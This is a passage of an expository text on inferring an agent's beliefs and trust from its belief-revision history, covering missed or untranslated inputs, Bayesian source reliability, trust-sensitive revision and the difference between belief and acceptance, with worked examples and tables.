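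The observer can also use this assumption to correct the explanation. If the explanation predicts a final belief that doesn't follow from θₙ, the observer adds that belief to Dₙ and reruns the algorithm. For the record ⟨(p, s, ∅), (q, ⊤, ∅)⟩, the observer predicted that the agent would still believe s, that Sam came. If p ∧ q turns out to be everything the agent believes, the observer adds s to D₂. Repeating this can strengthen the weakest core, but several cores may remain.

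Several can remain even if the observer knows everything the agent believed after every input. Nittka and Booth's example is

⟨(p, p, ∅), (q, p ∧ q, ∅), (r, p ∧ q ∧ r, ∅)⟩

where each θ now describes the agent's beliefs completely. The agent may have had no core and accepted three pieces of news, but the core p fits equally well. If the language has only these three letters, there are exactly sixteen acceptable cores. The agent believes exactly p after the first input, so its core must follow from p, and each of the sixteen non-equivalent sentences that follow from p explains the record. The observer still can't tell whether the agent would accept ¬p, because nobody has said anything to the agent that contradicts p.

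In Nittka and Booth's model, an observer who could choose the inputs could identify the core exactly, because acceptance depends only on the core, and the core never changes. Nittka and Booth consider choosing the inputs an interesting topic but don't pursue it. The observer would tell the agent one complete combination of facts at a time, such as ¬p ∧ q ∧ r, and see whether the agent accepts it. The core rules out exactly the combinations that the agent rejects. In the last example, the observer already knows that the core allows all four combinations in which p is true, so four more inputs are enough. The number of combinations doubles with every extra letter, so twenty letters could require more than a million inputs.

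This procedure also makes it impossible to learn what else the agent originally believed. Each combination that the agent accepts takes priority over its older beliefs outside the core. Once it has heard all the combinations, its response to any later input depends on the newest one that fits, and its original beliefs outside the core no longer affect its responses.

The observer can avoid this if several agents start in the same state. Nittka and Booth mention identical copies of a software agent in different situations, and an expert who brings the same background knowledge to different cases. For any core, the observer can convert each record into conditional beliefs about the same starting state, and so can pool them.

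Suppose the agent in the example about the match is a program, and a second copy hears only that the pitch was covered (r). It believes that the match is on, so its record is ⟨(r, ¬q, ∅)⟩. The rational closure for the two records together has a strongest layer of (p → q) ∧ (r → ¬q). The first copy heard both p and r, which together contradict this layer, so the observer no longer concludes that it believes the match is off. The new explanation gives the first copy no opinion about the match, although it actually believes that the match is on.

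With enough copies and a free choice of inputs, the observer could predict everything the agent will believe. Three letters give eight combinations of facts. The observer can find the core by telling each of eight copies a different combination. The observer can then tell each of at most 28 more copies that one of two combinations is true, to see which of the two the agent finds more natural. The resulting ranking determines all the agent's conditional beliefs, and therefore its response to any series of inputs. Human experts are less suitable because they remember the last case when they start on the next.

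## Allowing for inputs the observer missed or did not understand

The methods described so far require a complete record in which the observer understands every sentence. Nittka and Booth expect missed inputs to be the norm in real applications, since the agent or the observer may leave for a while between two conversations. The observer may also hear somebody speak to the agent without making out the words. *Reasoning About an Agent Based on Its Revision History with Missing Inputs* (Nittka, 2006) drops the assumption that the observer knows every input and mainly examines what the observer can still infer about the agent's core.

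Mishearing a sentence and missing it altogether cause different problems. An observer who hears a muffled sentence knows that the agent received one input at that point, but one who left the room doesn't know how many inputs the agent received in the meantime, if any.

### Sentences the observer does not understand

The observer writes a *placeholder*, χ, for a sentence whose content they don't know. It can stand for a whole input or part of one, so p ∧ χ is an input made up of p and something unknown. It can also stand for something the agent believed or did not believe. If the same χ appears twice, it stands for the same unknown sentence both times, as when an observer who doesn't speak Welsh recognises a Welsh sentence they have heard before.

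The observer can learn from these repetitions without knowing what the repeated sentence means. Suppose Ann hears p and responds with a Welsh sentence, then hears q and takes that sentence back. If χ stands for the Welsh sentence, the record is ⟨(p, χ, ∅), (q, ⊤, {χ})⟩. Ann gave up a belief on hearing q, as in the party example, so by vacuity she believed ¬q beforehand.

For the general case, Nittka and Booth turn the record into an ordinary one:

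1. Replace each placeholder with a new letter that appears nowhere else in the record.
2. Run the algorithm for the rational explanation.
3. Keep only what the resulting core says in the known vocabulary, meaning the letters of the original record.

If there is one new letter x, the observer can do the last step by writing the core twice, once with x replaced by ⊤ and once with x replaced by ⊥, and joining the two versions with "or".

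Suppose someone tells Ann that the Beatles came from Manchester, then adds something that the observer can't hear over a passing lorry. Ann replies that they did not come from Manchester. The record is ⟨(m ∧ χ, ¬m, ∅)⟩, where m stands for the claim about Manchester and χ for the part the observer missed. With x in place of χ, the algorithm returns the core ¬(m ∧ x), which becomes ¬m if x is true and ⊤ if x is false. The disjunction of these two results, ¬m ∨ ⊤, is equivalent to ⊤, so the observer can't attribute any core belief about Manchester to her.

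Ann rejected the input, and a rejected input changes nothing, so she already believed ¬m. But she may have rejected the whole sentence because of the part the lorry drowned out, and she might then accept m on its own. An observer who recorded only the audible half, as (m, ¬m, ∅), would wrongly conclude that she would never accept m.

### Why the meaning of the sentence does not matter

The agent's true core must entail the core that this method produces, whatever the unknown sentence meant. Let φ be the real meaning of χ and c* the agent's real core. Adding x ↔ φ to c* makes x behave exactly as φ does and, since x is a new letter, changes none of the agent's beliefs about anything else. So c* ∧ (x ↔ φ) is an acceptable core for the rewritten record, and it must entail c, the weakest such core.

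Now let c′ be the part of c in the known vocabulary. In any possible world where c* is true, we can choose x to be true exactly if φ is. This doesn't affect c* or c′, because neither mentions x, and it makes c* ∧ (x ↔ φ) true. This conjunction entails c, which entails c′, so c′ is true in that world too. Therefore c* entails c′.

An agent that follows the model will therefore reject every input that contradicts c′. The same reasoning shows that if the algorithm finds no explanation for the rewritten record, no meaning of χ would allow an explanation. Nittka and Booth also prove that c′ is an acceptable core for some meaning of the unknown sentences, so it is the weakest acceptable core for the original record.

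The new letter is necessary because the unknown sentence may be about something the record never mentions. Nittka and Booth report that Nittka had already given a record that has an explanation only if the unknown sentences can go beyond the known vocabulary. A simple record of this kind is

⟨(⊤, ⊤, {χ}), (χ, χ, {p, ¬p})⟩

Here the agent comes to believe the Welsh sentence only on hearing it, and still has no opinion on p. If p were the only letter, the sentence would have to be equivalent to p, ¬p, ⊤ or ⊥. But the agent believes neither p nor ¬p, would have believed ⊤ all along, and can't believe ⊥. Adding a new letter x solves this. One new letter for each placeholder is always enough, however many unfamiliar things the real sentences mention.

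### Inferring a belief from an untranslated sentence

Suppose a friend says something to Ann in Welsh, and she agrees. He then tells her in English that the trains are running (p). She replies that Bob will be at the meeting, then (q), and that the Welsh sentence is false after all. The observer knows just enough Welsh to recognise the sentence and to distinguish agreement from denial. The record is one of Nittka and Booth's examples:

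⟨(χ, χ, ∅), (p, q ∧ ¬χ, ∅)⟩

With x in place of χ, the algorithm needs two passes:

| Pass | Core | Combined inputs | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ⊤ | x, then x ∧ p | p → ¬x |
| 2 | p → ¬x | x ∧ ¬p, then p ∧ ¬x | ⊤ |

In the first pass, Ann has no core and believes both inputs, so she can't then deny x. The algorithm adds p → ¬x to her core. With this core, she gives up x when she hears p, and her belief about Bob comes from the starting sequence (⊤, (p ∧ ¬x) → q).

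| Time | What Ann believes under this explanation |
|---|---|
| before the first input | p → (¬x ∧ q) |
| after the Welsh sentence | x ∧ ¬p |
| after p | p ∧ q ∧ ¬x |

The core p → ¬x rules out no combination of truth values for p and q, because it is true whenever x is false. So the observer attributes no core belief to Ann in the known vocabulary. This is right, because the Welsh sentence may have meant that the trains weren't running. In that case, an agent with no core and an initial belief in p → q would have given the same responses.

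The explanation also has Ann believing ¬p after the Welsh sentence. To test whether this conclusion is safe, the observer adds ¬p to D₁, as for any other conclusion, and reruns the algorithm on

⟨(x, x, {¬p}), (p, q ∧ ¬x, ∅)⟩

In the first pass, the algorithm makes ¬x the core, so Ann rejects the Welsh sentence. But the first entry records that she believed it, so in the second pass the algorithm adds x and reaches a contradiction. The changed record has no explanation, whatever χ means, so we can safely conclude that Ann believed the trains weren't running. The friend may have told her that there was a strike, that the line had flooded, or something else that only she connected with trains.

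Nittka and Booth advise against looking for the most likely meaning of χ, because the agent's apparent beliefs depend heavily on the meaning chosen, and many of them would be unsafe to infer even if the observer knew the right one. They recommend keeping x and testing only conclusions in the known vocabulary. But they suggest future research comparing a fixed list of candidate meanings, since an observer may want to know which input set off a particular response.

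Knowing more about the agent's final beliefs doesn't necessarily help the observer work out what an unknown part of an input means. In the record ⟨(p ∧ χ, ⊤, ∅), (¬p, ¬p, ∅)⟩, suppose the observer doesn't understand χ but knows that ¬p is everything the agent believes at the end. The second input contradicts the first whatever χ means, so the observer learns nothing about χ.

### Inputs the observer never saw

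A missed input leaves no entry in the record. The observer can allow for one by inserting the entry (χ, ⊤, ∅), which records only that the agent received some input χ. The entry (χ, χ, ∅) would also record that the agent accepted χ.

Some records make sense only with such an entry. Suppose Ann hears that it rained overnight (p) and says that the match is off (q). She then hears again that it rained and says that the match is on:

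⟨(p, q, ∅), (p, ¬q, ∅)⟩

As before, hearing p a second time in a row can't change her mind about q, so the record has no explanation.

Now suppose somebody spoke to Ann between the observed inputs. Nittka and Booth show that one missed input, p → ¬q, is enough. Ann might have heard that if it rained, the match would go ahead indoors. She starts with the ordinary belief p → q and no core, believes p ∧ q after the first input, and switches to p ∧ ¬q after the missed one.

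The observer can't tell whether this is what she heard, but can infer that if there was a single missed input, it contradicted what she believed when it arrived. If it had been compatible with her beliefs, she would have kept q, and hearing about the rain again would not have changed that.

A missed input can also make a core belief unnecessary. In the record about Bob's Monday, the agent accepts that he will be in Paris (p), then hears that he will be in Rome (q) and concludes that he won't be in Paris:

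⟨(p, p, ∅), (q, ¬p, ∅)⟩

If the record is complete, then by Booth and Nittka's recalcitrance property the agent's core must entail q → ¬p. But suppose that, before the news about Rome, a colleague had told the agent that the Paris trip was off, and the agent had accepted it. The full record would then be

⟨(p, p, ∅), (¬p, ¬p, ∅), (q, ¬p, ∅)⟩

An agent with no core and no initial beliefs produces this record. It believes p, then ¬p, then q ∧ ¬p, because the news about Rome is compatible with what it had just heard about Paris. It does not rule out Bob visiting two cities in a day, and would accept p ∧ q if told that his plans had changed again.

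The observer doesn't have to guess what the colleague said. If the observer adds an entry (x, ⊤, ∅) between the two recorded ones, the algorithm returns the core ¬(p ∧ q ∧ x). Removing x from this core leaves no constraint on Paris and Rome.

The missed input also undermines the conclusion that, as soon as the agent heard Bob would be in Paris, it believed he would not be in Rome. This conclusion passed the safety test when the observer assumed the record was complete. But in the version with the cancelled trip, the agent had no opinion about Rome until it heard the news.

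### How many missed inputs to allow for

If the observer knows exactly how many inputs they missed and where, they insert that many entries and apply the method for placeholders. Usually they know less than this. Nittka and Booth consider three situations:

| What the observer knows | What the observer inserts |
|---|---|
| nothing about the number or the positions | one entry in every gap between recorded inputs |
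| the positions, but not the number | at each position, as many entries as there are recorded inputs after it |
| the largest possible number, but not the positions | one entry in every gap if that number covers all the gaps; otherwise that many entries, in every possible arrangement |

In the first situation, one entry per gap is enough to find the weakest core, even if the agent heard hundreds of sentences in each gap. The missed inputs that the agent still keeps after a particular recorded input, including those from earlier gaps, can be joined with "and" into one long sentence. If the agent had heard that sentence just before the recorded input, it would have ended up with the same beliefs. A record with ten inputs has nine gaps, so it needs nine new letters. Anything the agent heard before the first recorded input is already part of its initial state.

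When the observer knows where the agent could have received unrecorded inputs, they may not be able to insert a new sentence before every recorded input, so they may need to insert several in one place. For example, Nittka and Booth consider a record of five inputs in which the agent may have heard others only after the second and after the fourth. The observer inserts three entries after the second input and one after the fourth.

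Nittka and Booth present this bound as a claim. They sketch a proof of the main step, refer to Nittka's doctoral thesis for full proofs, and warn that several separate positions need some care. The following argument supports the claim. Suppose the agent heard a long series of inputs at one position that the observer missed. That series ranks the possible worlds. Of any two worlds, the better one makes true the newest missed input on which they differ.

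After each later recorded input, the agent works back to this series and keeps only the best worlds compatible with what it has already kept. These worlds all have the same rank, so if there are j later recorded inputs, at most j ranks matter. For each of these ranks, the observer can write a sentence that is true in exactly the worlds with that rank or a better one. Hearing these sentences from weakest to strongest has the same effect on the agent's recorded beliefs as hearing the whole series. The observer can do this for each position in turn, because only the agent's beliefs after recorded inputs have to match.

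In the third situation, there may be too few missed inputs to put one in every gap. The observer then has to try every arrangement. With ten recorded inputs and at most three missed ones, there are 165 ways to distribute three entries among the nine gaps. For each arrangement, the observer finds the core in the known vocabulary, then joins the cores with "or". The agent's real core entails the resulting sentence, but that sentence may not itself be an acceptable core, because it combines cores from different versions of the record. A conclusion about the agent's beliefs is safe only if it is safe in every arrangement.

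In all three situations, the observer should assume the largest number of missed inputs that their information allows. Any additional missed input could have been a tautology, which changes nothing, so a core that explains the record with fewer missed inputs also explains it with more. Assuming another missed input can therefore weaken the core but never strengthen it. An observer who assumes too few may predict that the agent will reject a sentence it would accept. An observer who assumes too many makes fewer predictions, but can still rely on the rejections they do predict.

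### What a missed input cannot explain

Before calling an agent stubborn, the observer should therefore check the evidence. If the evidence is how two inputs interacted, as in the case of Paris and Rome, the observer should be no more confident that the agent is stubborn than that it heard nothing between those inputs.

Under the [ρ, c] model, a missed input cannot explain a direct refusal, because ordinary inputs never enter the core. For the same reason, it cannot explain why the man denies both p and ¬p.

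This makes the model too confident about refusals. Take the earlier case in which Ann accepts m while only praising the band, then reads a biography of the Beatles and denies m. An observer who allows for a missed input between the two conversations writes

⟨(m, b, ∅), (x, ⊤, ∅), (m, ¬m, ∅)⟩

The algorithm still returns the core ¬m, because in the model an agent that had merely learned ¬m from a book would give it up on hearing m again. The observer therefore concludes that Ann never believed m and never will, although she believed it until she read the book.

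If the agent could also receive core inputs, as in Booth's fuller model, the biography could have added ¬m to her core. Nittka and Booth say their method can be adapted to cores that change, and refer to the thesis for details.

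## Telling a strong belief from distrust of the source

Under the [ρ, c] model, an agent rejects an input only if a core belief contradicts it. But when a man tells Ann where the Beatles came from and she doesn't believe him, she may think he is a poor source. To allow for this, the observer must consider both how sure she is of her own belief and how much she trusts him, which is easiest with probabilities.

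### Why one response is not enough

Let p be "the Beatles came from Liverpool". Ann's *prior* is the probability she gives p before the man speaks. His *reliability*, r, is the probability, in her view, that he reports the truth about a yes-or-no question, whichever answer is true. If he denies p, Bayes' rule gives

posterior odds of p = prior odds of p × (1 − r)/r

The odds of p are the probability that p is true divided by the probability that p is false. The man would deny p with probability 1 − r if p were true, and r if p were false.

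Suppose Ann's prior is 0.95, which is odds of 19 to 1, and r is 0.80. His denial divides the odds by four, and she ends up at about 0.83. If her prior were 0.90 and r were about 0.65, she would end up in the same place. Many other pairs give this result:

| Prior for p | Reliability | Belief in p after he denies it | Belief in q after he asserts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
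| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

In the last row, Ann thinks the man's word is worth no more than a coin toss, so she ignores it.

An observer who sees only whether she accepts the denial learns even less. If she accepts a claim when she ends up thinking it more likely than not, then by the formula she accepts the denial exactly when r is greater than her prior for p. A rejection shows that she was at least as sure of p as she was of the man, but she may not have been very sure of either.

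The last column shows how to separate the two explanations. Let q be a claim Ann has no opinion about, such as "the museum opens on Mondays". Her prior odds for q are 1 to 1, so when the man asserts q, her confidence in it becomes r. The observer can then multiply her posterior odds for p by r/(1 − r) to recover her prior odds for p.

This works only if she thinks the man is as reliable about museums as about bands. If she might not, the observer should choose a neutral question closer to the original one, such as the home town of a band she has never heard of.

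If the observer can't see degrees of confidence, surprising claims are useful. Someone who comes to believe a claim they had given a probability of 0.05 must put the source's reliability above 0.95. *Dynamic Logic of Trust-Based Beliefs* (2025) discusses a false tweet from the Associated Press, claimed by a group of hackers, about two explosions at the White House. Within two minutes, the S&P 500 fell by 0.95 per cent. Few investors can have expected explosions that day, so the fall suggests that they trusted the agency. It isn't proof, since investors might sell on a small chance of disaster or because others are selling.

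### When a claim changes the agent's opinion of the source

So far, Ann's trust in the man has stayed fixed. But if he tells her something she finds very unlikely, she may start to doubt him.

Suppose she thinks he is equally likely to be a good source (r = 0.9) or a random one (r = 0.5), and her prior for p is again 0.95. The table gives the probability of each case in which he denies p:

| | Good source | Random source | Total |
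|---|---|---|---|
| p is true | 0.0475 | 0.2375 | 0.285 |
| p is false | 0.0225 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| Total | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.32 |

After the denial, her belief in p is 0.285/0.32, or about 0.89. The probability that he is a good source falls from 0.50 to 0.07/0.32, or about 0.22.

We can detect this loss of trust from her other beliefs. If the man had told her earlier that the museum opens on Mondays, she would have believed it with confidence 0.70. After he denies p, that confidence would fall to about 0.59, although nobody has mentioned the museum again. Her belief in p isn't enough to detect the loss of trust, because a source with a fixed reliability of 0.70, the average of 0.9 and 0.5, would also have left her at 0.89.

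The order of the questions therefore matters. An observer who asks about the museum only after the denial will find a reliability of 0.59. If they assume that her trust never changed, they will calculate a prior for p of 0.92 instead of 0.95. It is better to ask the neutral question about the museum first, because the man's answer won't affect her trust. A good source and a random one are equally likely to tell her that the museum opens on Mondays.

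The more strongly Ann believed p beforehand, the less she trusts the man after he denies it. Her estimate of the chance that he is a good source would stay at 0.50 if she had no opinion on p, but would fall to 0.18 if her prior were 0.99. For a listener who gave p only a 0.05 chance of being true, the same denial would raise that estimate to 0.63.

It is often reasonable to trust a source less because it contradicts something you believe. If a stranger says that London is in France, a listener learns more about the stranger's reliability than about London. But this is sound only if the listener has good independent grounds for the original belief. If Ann judges sources this way and her belief is false, she will trust someone less for telling her the truth, and will then discount other true things that person says.

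Whether Ann recovers from the mistake depends on how she thinks bad sources behave. Suppose the man makes a series of independent checks and reports each time that p is false. The table compares two versions of Ann. Both start with a prior of 0.95 and a 0.50 chance that he is a good source, but one thinks a bad source would answer at random and the other thinks a bad source would always deny p.

| Denials so far | Belief in p, if he may be random | Chance he is good | Belief in p, if he may always deny it | Chance he is good |
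|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 |

The first Ann comes to trust him and changes her mind, because a random source would hardly ever deny p ten times in a row. The second Ann becomes a little less confident in p at first, but then returns towards her original view, because each denial makes her surer that he would deny p whether or not it was true. Her reasoning is correct given what she assumes about bad sources, but it keeps her from correcting her mistaken belief.

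In *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, Noor and Yang (2026) describe a milder form of entrenchment that can occur even when the agent thinks a bad source is merely random. Their agent is given a description of how a source produces its reports. She assigns probability τ to this description and the remaining probability to an alternative theory, ρ, of where the reports come from. A report raises her trust in the description exactly when, given her prior, the description makes that report more likely than ρ does.

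They then suppose the description is true and compare agents who have the same τ and ρ but different priors. If the described source is more accurate than ρ whichever answer is true, agents who already lean strongly one way move further in that direction on average. They call this *confirmatory updating*.

If the source really were 90 per cent accurate, Ann's average belief in p, weighted by how likely her prior makes each of its possible answers, would end up at about 0.97. If she had trusted it completely, the average would have stayed at 0.95. The effect reverses if ρ is the more accurate of the two. The amount of trust determines the size of the shift but not its direction.

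### Why the same evidence can drive people apart

In a 1979 experiment that Noor and Yang discuss, the psychologists Lord, Ross and Lepper gave people with different views on capital punishment the same mixed evidence about whether it deters crime. The participants became more convinced of their original positions, so the evidence increased their disagreement.

It looks irrational for two people to move in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence, and Bayes' rule does exclude the simplest version of this. If they agree on how likely the evidence would be if capital punishment deters crime, and how likely if it doesn't, they multiply their odds by the same number, so they can't move in opposite directions. If they do, and both are following Bayes' rule, they must disagree about something besides deterrence, such as how studies go wrong.

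Noor and Yang prove that whether a pair of conflicting reports makes an answer more credible to an agent depends on how she thinks the reports arise, not on her prior for the answer. People on opposite sides can therefore both become more confident only if they disagree about how the reports arise.

Suppose a supporter and an opponent of capital punishment each read one study that finds a deterrent effect and one that finds none. Both think each study has an even chance of being sound, and that a sound study reaches the right answer 80 per cent of the time. But the supporter thinks that, whatever the truth, 80 per cent of unsound studies find no effect, while the opponent thinks 80 per cent of them find an effect.

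| | Supporter | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in deterrence before | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Probability of the two findings if deterrence works | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Probability of the two findings if it does not | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Belief in deterrence after | 0.86 | 0.14 |

Each side expects bad studies to go against it, so it easily explains away the unwelcome finding and takes the welcome one as real evidence. The two sides can't both be right about bad studies, but neither has broken Bayes' rule. The participants in 1979 may not have reasoned this way, but because they could have, an observer can't conclude from opposite reactions alone that somebody was irrational.

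Differences in trust can come from an earlier disagreement. Suppose that Ann's prior for p is 0.95 and Bill's is 0.05, and both think a source is equally likely to be good (r = 0.9) or misleading (r = 0.1). When the source denies p, neither changes their mind about p, because they expect the source to be right only half the time. But Ann now gives it a 0.14 chance of being good, and Bill gives it 0.86.

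The source then tells them that the museum opens on Mondays. Neither had an opinion about this, but Ann's belief in it falls to 0.21 and Bill's rises to 0.79. An observer who heard only this second report would see two people with the same prior respond in opposite ways, with no sign that the cause was their disagreement about the Beatles.

### Finding out whom an agent trusts

Noor and Yang also show when an observer can infer an agent's trust in a source from her responses. In their set-up, the observer can use her choices between bets to work out her beliefs before and after a report, and can vary how the source is described.

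The method relies on a property called *homogeneity*. If an agent trusts the description completely, her response depends only on the ratios between the report's probabilities under the different possible answers, so making the report rarer by the same factor under every answer doesn't change her response. An agent with less than complete trust may respond differently, because a rare report makes her suspicious.

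They illustrate this with a text message asking for money, which most people find more suspicious from an acquaintance than from a relative. Suppose Ann thinks 60 per cent of relatives in need would send such a text, and 6 per cent of those not in need. For acquaintances, she puts the figures at 6 per cent and 0.6 per cent. In both cases the request is ten times as likely if the need is real. Her prior probability that the need is real is 0.10.

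| | Belief in the need, relative | Belief in the need, acquaintance |
|---|---|---|
| Complete trust in the text | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 10 per cent chance of a scammer, who always asks | 0.32 | 0.14 |

If Ann has the same prior for both people, no value of that prior could produce this gap under complete trust, so the gap is evidence of distrust.

Noor and Yang prove that the agent's responses to enough different descriptions determine τ uniquely, along with ρ if τ is below 1. The descriptions need to vary only slightly. The result holds if the agent treats at least one of the described sources as uninformative and satisfies the other conditions of Bayesian updating that they list.

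However, τ and ρ must stay the same as the description changes. They may change if the agent suspects a liar who adapts his lies to what he has promised, or if she judges a source by what it claims about itself. Complete trust also seems rare. Noor and Yang report that in an experiment by Hu (2026), 95 per cent of subjects behaved as though they were not completely confident in how their information arose.

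An observer who can question the agent freely can measure opinion and trust separately. Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues did this with a large language model in *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), to test a rule they had derived for how a listener should update both. Under their rule, agreement raises trust and disagreement lowers it. When a message is surprising, the listener mainly changes either their opinion or their view of the speaker, whichever they were less sure of. A listener who expects the speaker to mislead shifts their opinion away from what the speaker says.

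To measure changes in a model's opinion, researchers asked it which of two invented entities a set of records favoured. They then added contrary evidence until the model reversed its answer, once without any other opinion and once after an analyst with a stated track record had given a conclusion. The difference in how much evidence this took showed how far the analyst had moved the model. The change was in the predicted direction in 94.7 per cent of 550 measurements.

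To measure trust, the researchers asked the model how likely a speaker's judgement was to be sound, before and after the speaker agreed or disagreed with the model. Trust changed in the predicted direction in 86.0 per cent of 712 measurements, and the correlation between the predicted and measured sizes of the change was 0.85. The researchers fitted one overall scale in each experiment, so the results support the shape of the rule more than the exact amounts it predicts.

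### Distrust in the logic of belief revision

Logicians have added trust to belief revision without using probabilities. Booth and Hunter (2018), in *Trust as a Precursor to Belief Revision*, treat it as a filter on what the agent hears. For each source, the agent divides the possible worlds into groups, called cells, and trusts the source only to tell which cell the real world is in. If Π is this division, the agent replaces a report φ with

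Π[φ] = all the worlds in any cell that contains a world where φ is true

and then carries out an ordinary AGM revision by the result. This *trust-sensitive revision* is a kind of selective revision, in which the agent's view of the source determines which part of the input it accepts.

In one example, a doctor examines a patient who believes that he is well and that the stone in his necklace is a diamond. The patient trusts the doctor to tell illness from health, but not diamonds from other stones.

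| What the doctor says | What the patient takes from it | What he then believes |
|---|---|---|
| You are ill | he is ill | he is ill, the stone is a diamond |
| The stone is not a diamond | nothing | he is well, the stone is a diamond |
| You are ill and the stone is not a diamond | he is ill | he is ill, the stone is a diamond |

As in the example of the dinosaur and the tree, an observer who assumed the [ρ, c] model would wrongly conclude from the last row that the patient had already thought he was ill.

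Trust-sensitive revision also violates vacuity, so an observer can no longer infer from a rejection that the agent already believed the opposite. Booth and Hunter see no reason why an agent should believe an untrusted source just because the report fits its existing beliefs. The underlying AGM revision satisfies success, so under this rule the agent fails to believe a consistent report only if it distrusts the source. An observer who assumes the rule will therefore attribute every rejection to distrust rather than to the core.

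The observer also cannot assume that an agent who believes a source's "no" would believe its "yes". Booth and Hunter imagine a lamp that is bright with two good batteries, dim with one and dark with none. You supply one battery, which you believe works, and an adversary supplies the other. The adversary tests the lamp in private, and you trust him only to distinguish bright, dim and dark.

If someone says that his battery is dead, you believe him. If he says that it works, you don't believe him and still have no opinion about it, since he may have seen a dim light and assumed that your battery was the dead one. But if he says that both batteries work, you believe him, and so you believe that his works. Booth and Hunter call such an agent *manipulable*, because a source can sometimes convince it of a claim only by saying something else.

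Fariñas del Cerro, Herzig and colleagues had already used competence in 1998 to decide which statements an agent should accept in a dialogue. In Booth and Nittka's summary of this work, one axiom is that if a speaker is competent on the topic of a sentence and believes it, the sentence is true. Another is that a statement changes nothing outside its scope. In this work, everyone's competence is fixed and known in advance. Booth and Nittka suggest that it would be interesting to infer competence from the dialogue instead, which is what the observer has to do here.

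A source may also be dishonest. *Reports, Observations, and Belief Change* (Hunter, 2023) describes an agent that keeps a history of reports, believing those from sources it considers honest and ignoring the rest. The agent treats its own observations as highly reliable, and labels a source dishonest once the number of false reports reaches a set threshold.

Hunter's *Reasoning about Simultaneous Change in Trust and Belief* (2024) replaces the label with a whole-number score for each source. Lower scores mean more trust, and the agent trusts every source with a score of zero or below. After an observation, each report consistent with it lowers the sender's score by a fixed amount, and each report that contradicts it raises the score by a fixed amount. The agent then revises its beliefs by all the reports from sources it now trusts, in order, and finally by the observation.

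His example is a crime scene. The agent has no opinion on whether someone forced the door, and believes there is no crowbar in the house. Alma, whom it doesn't trust, reports a forced door and a crowbar. Juan, whom it does trust, reports neither. The agent then sees a crowbar. Here every change in trust is two points:

| Juan's score | Alma's score | Whom the agent trusts at the end | What it believes about the door |
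|---|---|---|---|
| −1, then 1 | 1, then −1 | Alma | someone forced it |
| −3, then −1 | 1, then −1 | both | nobody forced it |

In the first row, the agent goes back and accepts what Alma said about the door, although the crowbar itself is not evidence about the door. In the second, the agent still trusts Juan after one mistake, and his report overrides Alma's because it came later. An observer who knew the rule and Alma's starting score could therefore use the agent's belief about the door to infer how much it had trusted Juan.

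In this scheme, an agent loses trust in a source only when an observation contradicts what the source said, however strongly the agent already believed the opposite. Ann would not trust the man less just because he denied that the Beatles came from Liverpool. This prevents a mistaken belief from damaging a good source's reputation, but it also means someone could tell her that London is in France and she would trust them no less until she observed otherwise.

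## Inferring beliefs from actions when goals are unknown

So far the observer has assumed that the agent says what it believes. But people sometimes say things to be polite, to win an argument or to hide what they know. An observer who can't rely on what an agent says has to infer its beliefs from its actions.

### Believing a claim and going along with it

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished belief from acceptance. On his account, someone who believes a claim is disposed to feel that it is true, while someone who accepts it adopts a policy of using it as a premise. A defence lawyer may accept during a trial that her client is innocent while privately thinking he did it. Robert Stalnaker used "acceptance" more broadly, to mean treating a claim as true for some purpose. In this sense, belief is one kind of acceptance, but people also accept claims merely to keep a conversation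 going.

The lawyer *goes along with* the claim that her client is innocent, meaning she speaks and acts as if it were true. She doesn't believe it, so she doesn't accept it in the sense used in belief revision.

An observer who can't tell the difference may get any part of an entry wrong:

| What happens | What the observer writes | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's host says that the Beatles came from Manchester, and she politely agrees | (m, m, ∅) | θ: she doesn't believe m |
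| A suspect hears that the stolen car was red (r) and, to seem innocent, asks whether it really was | (r, ⊤, {r, ¬r}) | D: he already knew that it was red |
| A colleague says m to test whether Ann is listening; she sees through it and says she likes the band (b) | (m, b, ∅) | φ: she never took m as information |

The observer would also conclude from Ann's polite agreement that she will always accept m, although her core may rule it out. The suspect's entry has no explanation under the [ρ, c] model, but it would have none even if he had asked sincerely, so the lack of an explanation doesn't show that he was insincere.

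A careful liar is harder to catch because he can imagine what an innocent person would have believed at the start and answer every question as that person would. The observer can then find beliefs that explain the answers, but they are the beliefs of the person the liar is pretending to be. Further questions won't help the observer as long as the liar stays consistent.

### When an action looks like a rejection

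Suppose Ann is deciding whether to take an umbrella. Carrying it costs her 1, and getting wet would cost her 5. If she thinks the probability of rain is p, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected cost of 5p, so she takes it if 5p is greater than 1. In general, she takes it if

p > cost of carrying it / loss from getting wet

Her threshold is therefore 0.2. At first she thinks the probability of rain is 0.8. A forecast of dry weather then lowers her estimate to 0.25, and she still takes the umbrella.

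She now thinks it will probably stay dry, but an observer who sees only the umbrella would think she had rejected the forecast, perhaps because she distrusts the forecaster. Her odds of rain have fallen from 4:1 to 1:3, a factor of twelve, so if she thinks the forecaster is equally reliable on wet and dry days, she must expect the forecasts to be right about 92 per cent of the time.

The observer can also make the opposite mistake:

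| Belief in rain before and after the forecast | What Ann does before and after | How it looks | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, then 0.25 | takes it, takes it | she rejected the forecast | her belief moved a long way |
| 0.21, then 0.19 | takes it, leaves it | she accepted the forecast | her belief hardly moved |

These comparisons assume that the observer knows what Ann stands to lose. Otherwise, her carrying an umbrella shows only that p times her loss exceeds the inconvenience of carrying it. She may think rain is likely, or she may think it unlikely but be wearing a suit that water would ruin. For any probability of rain above zero, some loss is large enough to explain her choice.

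### Why bets do not settle the question

The observer could try to get around Ann's feelings about getting wet by offering her bets and setting the stakes. If she has no preference between winning £10 if it rains and winning £10 if it stays dry, she apparently thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely. This idea goes back to Frank Ramsey and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, and the statistician Leonard Savage gave it its standard form in 1954.

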